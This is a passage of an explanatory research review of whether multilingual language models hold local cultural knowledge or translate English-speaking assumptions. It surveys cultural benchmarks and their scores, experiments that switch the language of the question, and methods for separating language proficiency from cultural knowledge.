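# Do multilingual AI models carry local knowledge or translate English-speaking worldviews?

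## What it would mean to carry local knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text. Current models answer in dozens of languages, although most of the text they learn from is English. Researchers therefore ask whether a fluent answer in Telugu, Indonesian or Māori draws on local knowledge or restates what English speakers know and assume. Local knowledge means the facts, practices, concepts and norms known mainly within one community or region.

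Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is correct because the common pumpkin there has green skin. The question comes from research on bilinguals, which found that Japanese speakers learning English often say "green" even in English, and switch to "orange" if the question is about America. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Two one-word answers prove little, especially since the flesh of a Japanese pumpkin is orange. But they show why a foreign-sounding answer is hard to interpret, because a model may have the local knowledge and give it only when the question names the country.

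### Three explanations for a wrong local answer

When a model gets a local question wrong, the simplest explanation is that it never learned the fact, because the fact was absent from the training text or appeared too rarely. The model should then fail in the local language, in English, and when the user adds a country cue (words that name their country or culture, such as "I live in Turkey"). *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports roughly this pattern for the Igbo of Nigeria. Eight models answered open questions about Igbo culture in English and in Igbo. For six of them, neither the accuracy nor the richness of the cultural content changed significantly with the language. Five of the eight were less fluent in Igbo, but that is separate from the gap in cultural knowledge, which was already there in English.

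Failure across many models is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than failure in one. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a collection of exam questions from 86 countries, calls a question "knowledge-dark" when 23 models taken together do no better than chance on it in either language. Reliable success under another wording is evidence that a model does have the knowledge, but only if the model does better than it could by guessing. A country cue can make guessing easier. If a question offers one American and one Turkish option, the words "I live in Turkey" give the answer away.

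Another possibility is that the model has local knowledge but doesn't use it by default. The pumpkin answers fit this explanation best. When no country is named, the model answers as if the user were in an English-speaking setting, usually an American one. This tendency is called the English default here. If the explanation is right, adding a cue about the country should correct many answers without new training. It would be evidence against the explanation if the answers stayed as wrong as before.

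Asking a question in the language of the community it concerns might also bring out local knowledge. This is hard to test because models are less proficient in most languages than in English. A model could retrieve more about Nepal when asked in Nepali and still score worse because its Nepali is poor. To separate these effects, *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) measures how switching from English to the local language changes scores on culture-agnostic questions, whose answers are the same everywhere, and on culture-specific questions, which require knowledge of a particular place. If switching to Nepali lowers scores less on questions about Nepal than on culture-agnostic ones, the difference suggests that weak proficiency was hiding local knowledge.

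*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that, for everyday questions to chatbots, the language of the question alone changes the cultural content of the answer. If so, the English default also cannot fully explain the answers models give.

The remaining explanation, and the hardest to pin down, is that the model has local knowledge and uses it, but interprets it through English-speaking norms. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) warns of reasoning that looks coherent in the user's language but rests on English-centred concepts. Suppose a woman in Hyderabad writes in Telugu about a quarrel with her mother-in-law, in whose house she lives. The reply might get every fact right, including how the joint household works and which festivals it celebrates, and still treat the quarrel as a matter of personal boundaries, to be solved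 by moving out. Zaghouani borrows a definition of framing from the communication scholar Robert Entman that gives readers four things to look for: how a text defines the problem, what it names as the cause, how it judges the people involved, and which remedy it recommends.

If this explanation holds, a country cue should change the details of an answer (the names, the dishes, the currency) but not the diagnosis or the remedy. The explanation would be weakened if the diagnosis also moved toward what people in that place actually say. Checking this requires a record of local opinion, from a survey or from local experts. Without one, the explanation is nearly impossible to refute, because a determined critic can call almost any advice Western, including advice to move out, which plenty of people in Hyderabad would give her.

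One model can have all of these problems at once. It may have no information about a village's wedding customs, hold the country's voting age but give the American one unless told where the user lives, and frame family advice in an American way whatever the user adds. Each problem has a different remedy. Missing knowledge calls for more local text, while unused knowledge may need only a better prompt or some adjustment inside the model. If the problem is interpretation, more facts will not help much, and it matters who writes and rates the answers the model learns from.

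### How a model acquires what it knows

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a small piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of predictions. The model picks up facts that recur in the text, along with the habits of the people who wrote it, because both help with prediction. If most sentences about pumpkins come from people who carve orange ones at Halloween, the model learns to predict "orange" when a text describes a pumpkin's color.

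In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers show the model examples of good answers, collect ratings of its own answers, and train it further toward what the raters preferred. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. The example answers are a likely source of English-speaking norms because, as Zaghouani notes, the datasets for this kind of training are almost entirely English. A model could therefore be pretrained on a good deal of Telugu and still learn what a helpful reply looks like mainly from English examples.

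The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the list through a series of processing steps called layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds a correction to the list, computed from that token's list and those of the tokens before it. The list at a given layer is called the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

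A model's hidden states can contain information that never reaches its answer. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) argues this from mythological knowledge in 18 open models, and finds that asking in English and asking in the culture's own language bring out partly different parts of what a model has stored. If this holds generally, a wrong answer alone doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

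The same machinery explains how skill in one language can transfer to another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku processed simple sentences translated into several languages. The processing overlapped, which suggests a set of concepts shared between languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar internal features across them, with the language-specific part emerging in later layers. A model that learned long division mostly from English pages can therefore do long division in Telugu, provided the Telugu words lead to the shared features. How much one language helps another varies by pair. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of 774 training experiments, measured the benefit for 1,444 pairings.

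However, transfer carries assumptions along with skills. If the Japanese word for pumpkin leads to the same internal concept as the English word, it may also lead to the color orange. In *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, a synthesis of more than 50 papers, Bagheri Nezhad (2026) points out that research on transfer focuses mostly on when one language helps another, and much less on whether local norms or region-specific knowledge transfer too.

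### Four things an answer can get right or wrong

Facts are the easiest to test. Romanou and colleagues separate three kinds of questions: those whose answer depends on the country, such as the voting age or a speed limit; those about well-documented facts of a place, such as a major historical event; and those whose answers are found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and vernacular cooking. An English-language encyclopedia will usually cover the historical event, while the folk practice is local knowledge in the strict sense. Defaulting to English-speaking countries is a problem mainly for the first kind, because a model may have learned the right speed limit but give another country's.

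Everyday norms concern what people expect of one another, such as who pays, who speaks first, and whether a host may offer a guest wine. Someone can know a norm without acting on it, as when they wear shoes into a house where they know to take them off. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) therefore scores how appropriate a model's answers are for Arab users instead of how much the model can recall. For all but one of the models, answers were less appropriate when the same prompts were in English or Chinese.

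Concepts determine how an answer divides up a problem. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Danish word *kop*, which can mean a cup or a mug, so a translator has to see the object to know which. Languages also differ in how they divide up kinship and spatial relations. In one dataset the paper cites, about a quarter of the concepts sampled from non-Western cultures had no counterpart in WordNet, a large database of English words and meanings. The concepts that frame a quarrel, an illness or a debt also differ between cultures, and they are much harder to check than words for everyday objects.

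Wording is the last of the four. In Polish, a polite offer of help can use the imperative, which would sound rude in English, where the polite form is a question. An answer can therefore be in grammatical Polish but follow English manners. Idiomatic wording can also express a foreign diagnosis, which readers who judge by fluency will miss.

Studies of "culture" in language models measure different aspects of carrying local knowledge. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers and found that they studied nine distinct abilities, including recalling cultural facts, predicting survey responses, behaving in line with a culture's values and translating with cultural nuance. A model that scores well on one of these abilities may not score well on another.

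*Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) also raises a more basic objection to testing culture through facts. Drawing on sociolinguistics, it argues that people enact culture with one another and that a collection of facts about it is a poor substitute. Sentences like "in Japan, people do such-and-such" are explicit talk about behaviour, and a model that learns from them learns mainly stereotypes. This is a good argument against treating a quiz score as cultural competence, but a weaker one against using a quiz to check whether a model knows a particular fact.

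### Language and culture

Much of the research treats the language of a question as a sign of the asker's culture, because every question comes in some language and few users mention their country. But *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) observes that a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who differ in their clinical norms, their beliefs about illness and the care they can get. Romanou and colleagues found that the advantage of asking in Spanish rather than English also varied by country. It was larger than the Spanish average for questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and smaller for questions about Panama and Uruguay.

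Models can even distinguish less between countries when asked in the language those countries share. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared models' answers for 14 Arabic-speaking countries. In Arabic, the models gave the same answer for all 14 on 66.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 46.5 per cent in English, although surveys show real differences between those countries. Someone in Sudan who asks in Arabic may therefore get a generic Arab answer instead of a default American one.

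Societies also use several languages at once. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) notes that in Luxembourg, Luxembourgish is the national language, German is also official, and the law is written in French. A Luxembourger therefore has good reason to ask a legal question in French, but the model can't tell from the language alone that the user isn't in France. Hershcovich and colleagues note that a fairly homogeneous culture spans several languages in the Nordic countries, and they reject the idea that English carries a single worldview. A user in Lagos who writes in English can get an American answer as easily as a user in Osaka can.

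### Low-resource languages, and which languages the studies cover

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data to train on, however many people speak it. Labelled data is text that people have marked with the right answers, such as sentences paired with their translations. The usual scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts some 2,500 languages into six classes. It counts labelled datasets in two large catalogues and uses Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text.

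| Class | Resources in 2020 | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Almost none of either kind | Warlpiri, Dahalo, Wallisian | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
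| 4, "Underdogs" | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, "Winners" | Large amounts of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Languages with more speakers do not always have more resources. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) lists Telugu, with its tens of millions of speakers, in class 1. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) finds that Cherokee, with about 2,000 speakers, has better digital support than Greenlandic, which has about 50,000 speakers and official status. Its review of 150 papers found no agreed meaning of "low-resource". Some papers use the term for a lack of data, others for a lack of software, trained linguists or money. Papers also disagree on the cut-off. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) counts languages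 up to class 3 as low-resource, while several papers it surveyed apply the term to Basque, which is in class 4.

The classes are also six years old, and some languages have gained text since. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text for pretraining, covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. For many of the smaller languages, though, almost all of that text comes from the Bible or Wikipedia. A translated Bible can teach a model a language's grammar and much of its vocabulary, but next to nothing about how its speakers marry, farm or settle a debt.

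A study with "multilingual" in its title may therefore leave out most languages. Veselovsky and colleagues worked with English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Zhang and colleagues covered 13 languages, of which the least resourced were Telugu and Nepali, both in class 1. Neither study includes a language from class 0, which contains nearly nine in ten of the classified languages, so their results may not carry over to languages that models can barely write.

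Broader collections of tests include more languages from the lower end of the scale, but they test few kinds of task in them. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and counted 219 languages. None were Oceanic, the branch that includes Māori, Fijian and Samoan. The 160 languages in classes 0 to 2 typically had tests for one to three kinds of task, compared with a median of 14 for the languages in class 5. For class 0, more than half of the test entries involved translation or sorting texts by sentiment and topic, and a model can do well at both without knowing anything about the speakers' laws, food or families.

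## Tests of local knowledge

The most direct way to find out what a model knows about a place is to give it an exam. Researchers build these exams, called benchmarks, by translating an English exam, filling in one template for every country, or collecting questions that local people wrote. The method largely determines what a score means, because a model can do very well on an exam translated into Latvian without knowing anything about Latvia.

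### Three ways to build a test

The cheapest way to make a test in another language is to translate an existing one. The usual source is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 2020 collection of more than 15,000 English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Its makers took the questions from public sources such as practice tests for the American medical licensing exam. One question asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492 according to the nursery rhyme, and offers "calm", "blue", "windy" and "really big". *LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025) translated this question and 111 others into Latvian and into Giriama, a Bantu language with about 700,000 speakers, most of them in Kilifi County in Kenya. A Latvian who had never heard the American rhyme would have to guess. In Latvian, the question tests whether a model can read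 the language and knows an American rhyme, not whether it knows anything about Latvia.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses 500 question templates to ask the same things about 16 countries and regions. The researchers collected questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work from native speakers in those places and removed any that made sense in only one place. One template asks for a common snack for preschool children in "your country", and the researchers replaced those words with the name of each place. Five local people then answered each question. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of the local answers. A second version, available only in English, is multiple choice. Its correct option is the most common local answer, and its wrong options are answers from other countries.

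Because everyone gets the same questions, scores for Iran and Mexico can be compared. But Myung and colleagues dropped questions that fit only one place, which excluded much of what is strictly local knowledge. The test covers topics like snacks and school sports, but not a ceremony that exists in only one valley.

Questions written locally can test local knowledge. INCLUDE, the predecessor of the INCLUDE-2.0 exam collection, takes multiple-choice questions from regional exams in 44 languages. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), published in July, uses 1,064 questions that speakers wrote first in their own language instead of translating them from English. The writers worked from sources such as Japan's National Diet Library, the French government's database of laws and regional web forums, and each question has one short, checkable answer. One Malay question, about funerals among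 the Murut Kolor of Borneo, is how many times mourners finally strike the gong for a man and how many for a woman.

### American content in a translated exam

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, measured how much of MMLU depends on knowing a particular place. They recruited 200 annotators to read 2,850 of the questions, 50 from each subject, and mark any that required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. At least three people read each question. The annotators marked 792 questions, or 28 per cent, as "culturally sensitive".

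Among the questions that the annotators tied to a single culture, 86.5 per cent concerned Western culture, and about three quarters of those required knowledge of the United States. African cultures accounted for 1.1 per cent and Indigenous cultures for 0.7 per cent. Of the regional labels, 64.5 per cent were for North America and 20.4 per cent for Europe. The American content is concentrated in the humanities, where annotators marked 68 per cent of the questions, compared with only about 3 per cent in science and mathematics. The instructions in the subject "Moral Scenarios" are to judge by moral standards in the US, and they stay the same in a faithful translation into Yoruba.

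Most of MMLU doesn't have this problem. A translated chemistry question is a fair test of whether a model can do chemistry in Telugu. Singh and colleagues released their version in 42 languages and labelled the two kinds of question so that others can report them separately. The overall score is misleading when someone reads it as a measure of how well a model serves Telugu speakers.

Singh and colleagues also found that the 14 models they tested scored higher, on average, on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others. They attribute this to subject matter, because the sensitive questions come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where models do better than in science and medicine. In a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind, average scores were lower on the culturally sensitive ones. Both results provide little evidence about local knowledge, because the culturally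 sensitive questions mostly concern American culture.

The researchers put more weight on rankings. An average of 3.4 models in each language changed places from the whole-sample ranking when only the culture-agnostic questions were counted, and 5.7 when only the culturally sensitive ones were. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because culture-agnostic questions make up 72 per cent of the sample and a ranking based on them was therefore bound to resemble the ranking on the whole.

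### Where scores stand in 2026

BLEnD (Myung and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on short-answer questions about different places. The models averaged 79 per cent on the United States, 51 per cent on Iran in Persian, 21 per cent on northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12 per cent on Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4, the best of them, scored 57 points higher on its best place than on its worst. Models also did better on North America in CulturalBench, a set of 1,227 multiple-choice questions from the same period.

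The newest results on this kind of test come from *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), a competition in which 62 teams submitted final answers. The organisers extended BLEnD to 33 language-place pairs, 17 of them new. For comparison, they ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with a plain instruction and no outside help. On the original questions, it scored 80 per cent for the United States, 35 per cent for Ethiopia in Amharic and 32 per cent for northern Nigeria in Hausa. The gap is somewhat narrower than GPT-4's but still close to 50 points.

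The new questions are a better guide, because no model could have seen their answers in BLEnD's public release. GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 per cent on the short-answer version. The top-ranked team also averaged 59.5 per cent, using a newer model, GPT-5.2, and giving it passages from a store of regional documents. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores for seven of the new places.

| Place and language | Short answers, local language (%) | Short answers, English (%) | Multiple choice, English (%) |
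|---|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| Bulgaria, Bulgarian | 60.2 | 57.0 | 99.2 |
| Ecuador, Spanish | 53.2 | 61.2 | 99.2 |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0 | 53.6 | 93.2 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |

The gap between places remains when all the questions are in English. In English, GPT-4.1 scored 85 per cent on questions about Singapore, 72 on Australia, 47 on Sri Lanka and 43 on Morocco. The model's poor Arabic or Tamil can't explain that difference, though it may explain why the scores for Morocco and Sri Lanka were even lower in those languages.

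The multiple-choice scores could be misleading on their own. One model gets 99 per cent on Bulgaria, but when it has to produce its own answers, only about 60 per cent of them match one that Bulgarians gave. Part of the difference arises because the multiple-choice version leaves out questions with no typical local answer. Its wrong options also come from other countries, so a model can choose correctly by telling a Bulgarian dish from a Japanese one, without knowing what Bulgarians eat for breakfast.

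High scores on the original 2024 BLEnD questions are also no longer reliable evidence that a model has local knowledge. The top-ranked team scored 100 per cent on China in Chinese and 97.8 per cent on Ethiopia in Amharic, far above its scores on the new places. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that the developers of GPT-5 and Gemini trained their models on the published answers. The documents the team's system searched may also have contained those answers.

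MSQA is harder. Chen and colleagues tested 21 models in 11 languages, asking each question five times. Their main score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of all questions a model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions it answers correctly. This average stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by answering only the questions it is likely to get right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 68.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6, and the weakest model scored 26.2. Developers have released stronger models since.

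Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly by language. Doubao 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, came a close second to Gemini on the Chinese questions with 55.7, but scored 27.6 on the Japanese ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French, 16.9 in Thai and 11.3 in Chinese. Chen and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but Claude gave no definite answer to 39 per cent of the questions overall, and when it did answer, it was right more often than any other model except Gemini. If most of the questions it left unanswered were in Thai and Chinese, its low scores there reflect caution as much as ignorance, and "I don't know" is better for users than an invented answer.

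Chen and colleagues use the term "Locality Effect" for the general pattern that a model's cultural knowledge follows the coverage of its training text more closely than its overall fluency does. This is plausible, but they inferred the coverage rather than measuring it. English is also not always the strongest language, since GPT-5.5 scored higher on the French, Russian and Korean questions than on the English ones. Some of that difference may come from the difficulty of the questions, which varies by language. The Japanese set has more hard items, and the Thai and Portuguese sets have more easy ones. Comparing two models in one language is therefore safer than comparing one model across languages.

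Another July study, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026), tested 30 models on quiz questions written for people. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and much smaller than the leading commercial ones. On 3,300 questions that were the same in six European languages, the models averaged 51 per cent correct in English and French and between 45 and 47 per cent in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

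Models did best on history and geography and worst on music, films, celebrities and news. All 30 correctly gave the diameter of the golden sphere in Auroville, a planned town in India, but only four identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a market trader. *The Hunger Games* is American, so weak everyday knowledge is not limited to places that English-speaking writers ignore. An encyclopedia covers Auroville's architecture, while film details are scattered across pages that repeat them less often.

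Mosolova and Seddah also sorted a larger French question set by continent, and most models scored higher on questions about North America than on those about Europe. Even a model trained only on German text scored 44 per cent on North America and 38 per cent on Europe. American content seems to reach models through other languages too, since Germans also write about American films. But the comparison is rough because some of the European questions are about French cheeses, Belgian beers and forgotten comedians, whereas many of the African ones are about ancient Egypt and famous cities. That may be why models did well on Africa.

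### Web search, repeated answers and local models

Chen and colleagues tested whether web search can make up for missing local knowledge by giving several models the same search results before they answered. GPT-5.2 and a small Doubao model gained four to five points, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 18.5 per cent. The researchers attribute the limited gains partly to the search, because local sources are often poorly indexed, and partly to the models, which may receive the right passage but fail to connect it with the question. They used one search system and a handful of models, leaving out Gemini because they could not connect it, so a better search engine might help more. In a preliminary experiment with two small models, Mosolova and Seddah found that a search tool improved quiz scores.

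Chen and colleagues also asked models the same question up to 32 times. A model's best result counts a question as correct if any attempt is right, while its worst result requires every attempt to be right. The gap between the two grew large. Gemini's best result was well above its score from a single attempt, and they conclude that the model sometimes gets the right answer without reliably knowing it.

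That conclusion seems right for someone who asks once and cannot tell a lucky attempt from an unlucky one. But the experiment also gives evidence about whether models lack the knowledge. If the answer is a month or a small number, 32 guesses will often include it by chance. A model is unlikely to guess the name of an embroidery technique or a dialect word, so even one success in 32 suggests that it has some trace of the fact. Chen and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain is luck. Even the best result stayed low for the questions where knowledge was weakest.

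The models' own confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Most of the models tested were right only 20 to 50 per cent of the time on answers they rated as more than 90 per cent certain.

A model built for one language might do better than a general model of the same size. CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answered 11 of the 84 French questions correctly (13.1 per cent). Qwen3, a general multilingual model of the same size, answered 3 correctly (3.6 per cent). The models also differ in design and training, and Chen and colleagues present the comparison only as a trend. Size made a bigger difference. Mistral 7B, a European model about four times as large, got 19 questions right, and GPT-5.5 scored 66.5 on the French questions by the main measure. A French speaker asking about France is still better off with a large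 general model than with a small French one.

### What a low score can mean

Some evidence suggests that models score low because they lack the local knowledge being tested. When Chen and colleagues translated their questions into English, the score rose only from 21.1 to 25.5. If the problem were only weak Thai or Korean, translation should have helped more. A search found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so training mainly on English pages would rarely have exposed a model to the answers.

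In almost half of the wrong answers, the model named the wrong custom, belief, object or symbol, often a better-known one from the same region or topic. Only 3 per cent of the errors came from translating a fixed expression too literally. Myung and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4's errors in 2024. When asked about food in West Java, it kept answering "seblak", a famous local dish, whatever the question was. Many of its answers about North Korea described South Korea, and its answers about Azerbaijan often described neighbouring countries. None of these errors defaulted to an English-speaking culture. A model that lacks facts about Azerbaijan seems to borrow from the nearest place it has more information about.

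Giriama is the clearest case of weak proficiency lowering a score. Etori and colleagues gave six leading models of 2024 the same 112 MMLU questions in English, Latvian and Giriama, and the average scores were 84, 74 and 48 per cent. Because the questions were the same, the models lost those points because of the language or the translation. Human editing of the machine-translated Latvian raised scores by three points, which could be chance. The researchers could not try machine translation for Giriama, because the software kept misidentifying it as Swahili, and they relied on a single translator. Tests such as BLEnD and MSQA cannot separate this loss from missing knowledge without a control, which the next section covers.

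The test itself can be at fault. To mark short answers, Ousidhoum and colleagues reduced words to their basic forms and looked for an exact match with a local answer. They avoided looser matching because "croissant" and "cake" are close in meaning but are different breakfasts. But Persian words take many forms, and when one team had people mark its Persian answers, the human markers scored the system 18 points higher than the automatic marking did. That gap is larger than many of the differences between countries. Test makers can also make basic factual errors. The 2026 paper gives the language of the West Java questions as Javanese, but it is Sundanese.

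How Chen and colleagues chose their questions also keeps scores down. They encouraged writers to test questions on commercial models first, and flagged any question that models answered correctly in more than three trial runs. Reviewers could then revise or replace it. The resulting test separates strong models from weak ones, but a score of 55 doesn't show that a model knows 55 per cent of what there is to know about a culture, because the test leaves out some of the easy questions.

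Local people also disagree on some questions. On average, the most common answer to a BLEnD question came from 3.16 of the five people asked, or 63 per cent. If only that answer counted, a typical local would get more than a third of the questions wrong. Myung and colleagues avoid this by accepting any answer that one of the five gave, but five people, sometimes from the same town, will not think of every normal snack, and a model that names one they missed gets no credit. In northern Nigeria the researchers received nearly two "I don't know" responses per question, against fewer than one in South Korea. Some of the questions people there couldn't answer were probably about sports or holidays that matter little in the region, which is a weakness of using one template everywhere.

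It is hard to say how bad 43 per cent on Morocco is without a score for local people. Mosolova and Seddah made a small start by giving five French-speaking colleagues in Paris the quiz questions from the six topics on which models scored highest and the six on which they scored lowest. The models did better than the people on the first six topics and worse on the other six. The people's scores also fell steadily as the questions got harder, but on the models' six worst topics, the models scored close to chance even on questions for beginners. This suggests that the models lack knowledge of whole topics, though five people are too few to settle it.

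### The objection that culture is more than facts

*Culture is Not Trivia* argues that culture is not a collection of facts, an objection that would apply to better questions too. Bagheri Nezhad describes several related complaints. One group of critics calls the approach "trivia-centered". Another found that open-ended questions can lead to different conclusions from multiple choice, because a model can express doubt or give a plausible answer that the test makers did not list (the later section on advice covers such tests). A survey of 105 benchmarks found that most describe culture at the level of nations, majority populations and dominant languages, so the same answer key covers people who live very differently, such as a Basque shepherd and a banker in Bilbao.

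The test makers concede much of this. Ousidhoum and colleagues say that they use national and regional borders because it makes the work feasible, and that anthropologists mean something broader by culture. Mosolova and Seddah make a smaller claim, since they test everyday facts and do not try to measure norms or worldviews. Chen and colleagues offer the most substantial defence. They argue that a model can have local knowledge and still apply it badly, but cannot give reliable help without it. Their example is a Japanese shopping assistant that recommends an envelope for condolence money, a task where tact cannot replace knowledge of the custom. Japanese custom calls for a knot that does not come undone, because a bow suggests a wish for another funeral.

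This is a good defence of the envelope question, but not of every question in MSQA. One of the Russian questions asks for the city and date of the first congress of Tver's zemstvo doctors, who worked for the elected local councils of the Russian Empire. The answer is Tver, 7 June 1871. Hardly any Russians know this, and a model could advise Russians well for years without knowing it. Chen and colleagues say that their hardest questions are a stress test and do not reflect what matters in daily life. They report no scores for ordinary native speakers, so a low score on MSQA shows gaps in a model's knowledge but doesn't show that the model knows less than local people.

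The critics' objection is a weak defense of a low score on questions that most local people can answer, such as what children eat at school. If a model answers such questions correctly about Singapore but not about Morocco, it knows less about Morocco.

### Languages still untested

The newest tests leave out most of the world's languages. Mosolova and Seddah cover six, all European and none low-resource. MSQA has no Arabic, Hindi, Swahili or Turkish. The SemEval task covers a wider range, including Amharic, Hausa, Assamese, Sundanese, Irish and Basque, but it has no Telugu, Nepali or Yoruba. Singh and colleagues include those three, but only through translated MMLU questions, which test how well a model understands Telugu, for example, more than what it knows about Telangana.

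None of these four covers an Indigenous language of the Americas or Australia, or any Oceanic language. MSQA does contain a question, written in English, about which term people use in place of "Māori English", given that non-Māori speak this variety too. The expected answer is "Aotearoa English".

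## Experiments that change the language of the question

When a model gets a question about Telangana wrong in Telugu, it may lack the fact, or its Telugu may be weak. One way to check is to ask the same question in English. Researchers have done this many times since 2024, with conflicting results. Some found that models do best in English even on questions about other countries, while others found that they do best in the local language.

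### English or the local language?

Most of the evidence that models answer better in English comes from questions that have nothing to do with culture. In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, school arithmetic problems in Swahili, Thai, Bengali and Telugu. The model solved 27 per cent of the problems when it reasoned in those languages, and 73 per cent when Google Translate first put the problems into English.

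Liu and colleagues tested models on exam questions about language and social science from several countries. Translating the questions into English helped Llama 2, which Meta trained mainly on English text, in every language, but it lowered the scores of two Chinese models on Chinese questions. Translation can also distort a local question. In the English version of a Swahili exam question that asks pupils to complete a proverb, two of the four options became "sedation" and "smallpox".

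Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that models generally answer questions about a country better in the local language. They took everyday questions from BLEnD and varied the country and the language separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70 on questions about China in English and 76 in Chinese. On questions about the United States, it scored 83 in English and 82 in Chinese. Across eight models, asking in the local language raised the average score by 8.8 points for China and 15.7 for Indonesia, but lowered it by about one point for Iran. They attribute the Iranian result to models with little or no Persian in their training.

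In *Language Specific Knowledge*, Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) varied the language in which models reasoned. They found that models sometimes did better on questions about social norms when they reasoned in a language other than English, even a low-resource one. Choosing the language well improved accuracy by a relative 10 per cent on average, for example from 60 to 66 per cent. The best language need not be the one spoken in the place concerned.

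In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), almost all models did better on Chinese and Korean questions in the original language than in English translation. This was true even of Llama 3 models, which mostly answered in English whatever the language of the question. For them, the benefit seems to come from reading the question in Korean rather than answering in it.

Results from two collections of locally written questions also favour the local language, at least partly. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), which covers 31 languages, models usually did better in the original language than in English, though not in Hindi. In *BertaQA* (2024), most models did worse in Basque than in English, but one further trained on Basque text did best on Basque topics in Basque and on world topics in English. By contrast, *Do You Know About My Nation?*, which tested eight models on 49,280 questions about nine countries,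 reports that models often answered questions about a country more accurately in English than in the country's main language.

These results are easier to reconcile if a raw score reflects both the model's proficiency in the language and its access to local knowledge. Which effect is larger would then depend on the model, the language and how local the question is.

### Separating proficiency from local knowledge

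*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tried to measure the two effects separately. The study asked culture-agnostic and culture-specific questions in both English and the local language, so each model has four scores for each language. It covers 13 languages and about 80 models.

The culture-agnostic questions, 2,058 per language, came from Global MMLU, a translated exam. The culture-specific ones came from local exams, including the first version of INCLUDE. Native speakers picked out those that needed local knowledge, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. The researchers kept only the questions whose translations got the top rating from native speakers. Every culture-specific question named the country in both languages, so the model never had to guess which country was meant, and the experiment doesn't test the English default.

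The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so subtracting one set's percentages from the other's would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

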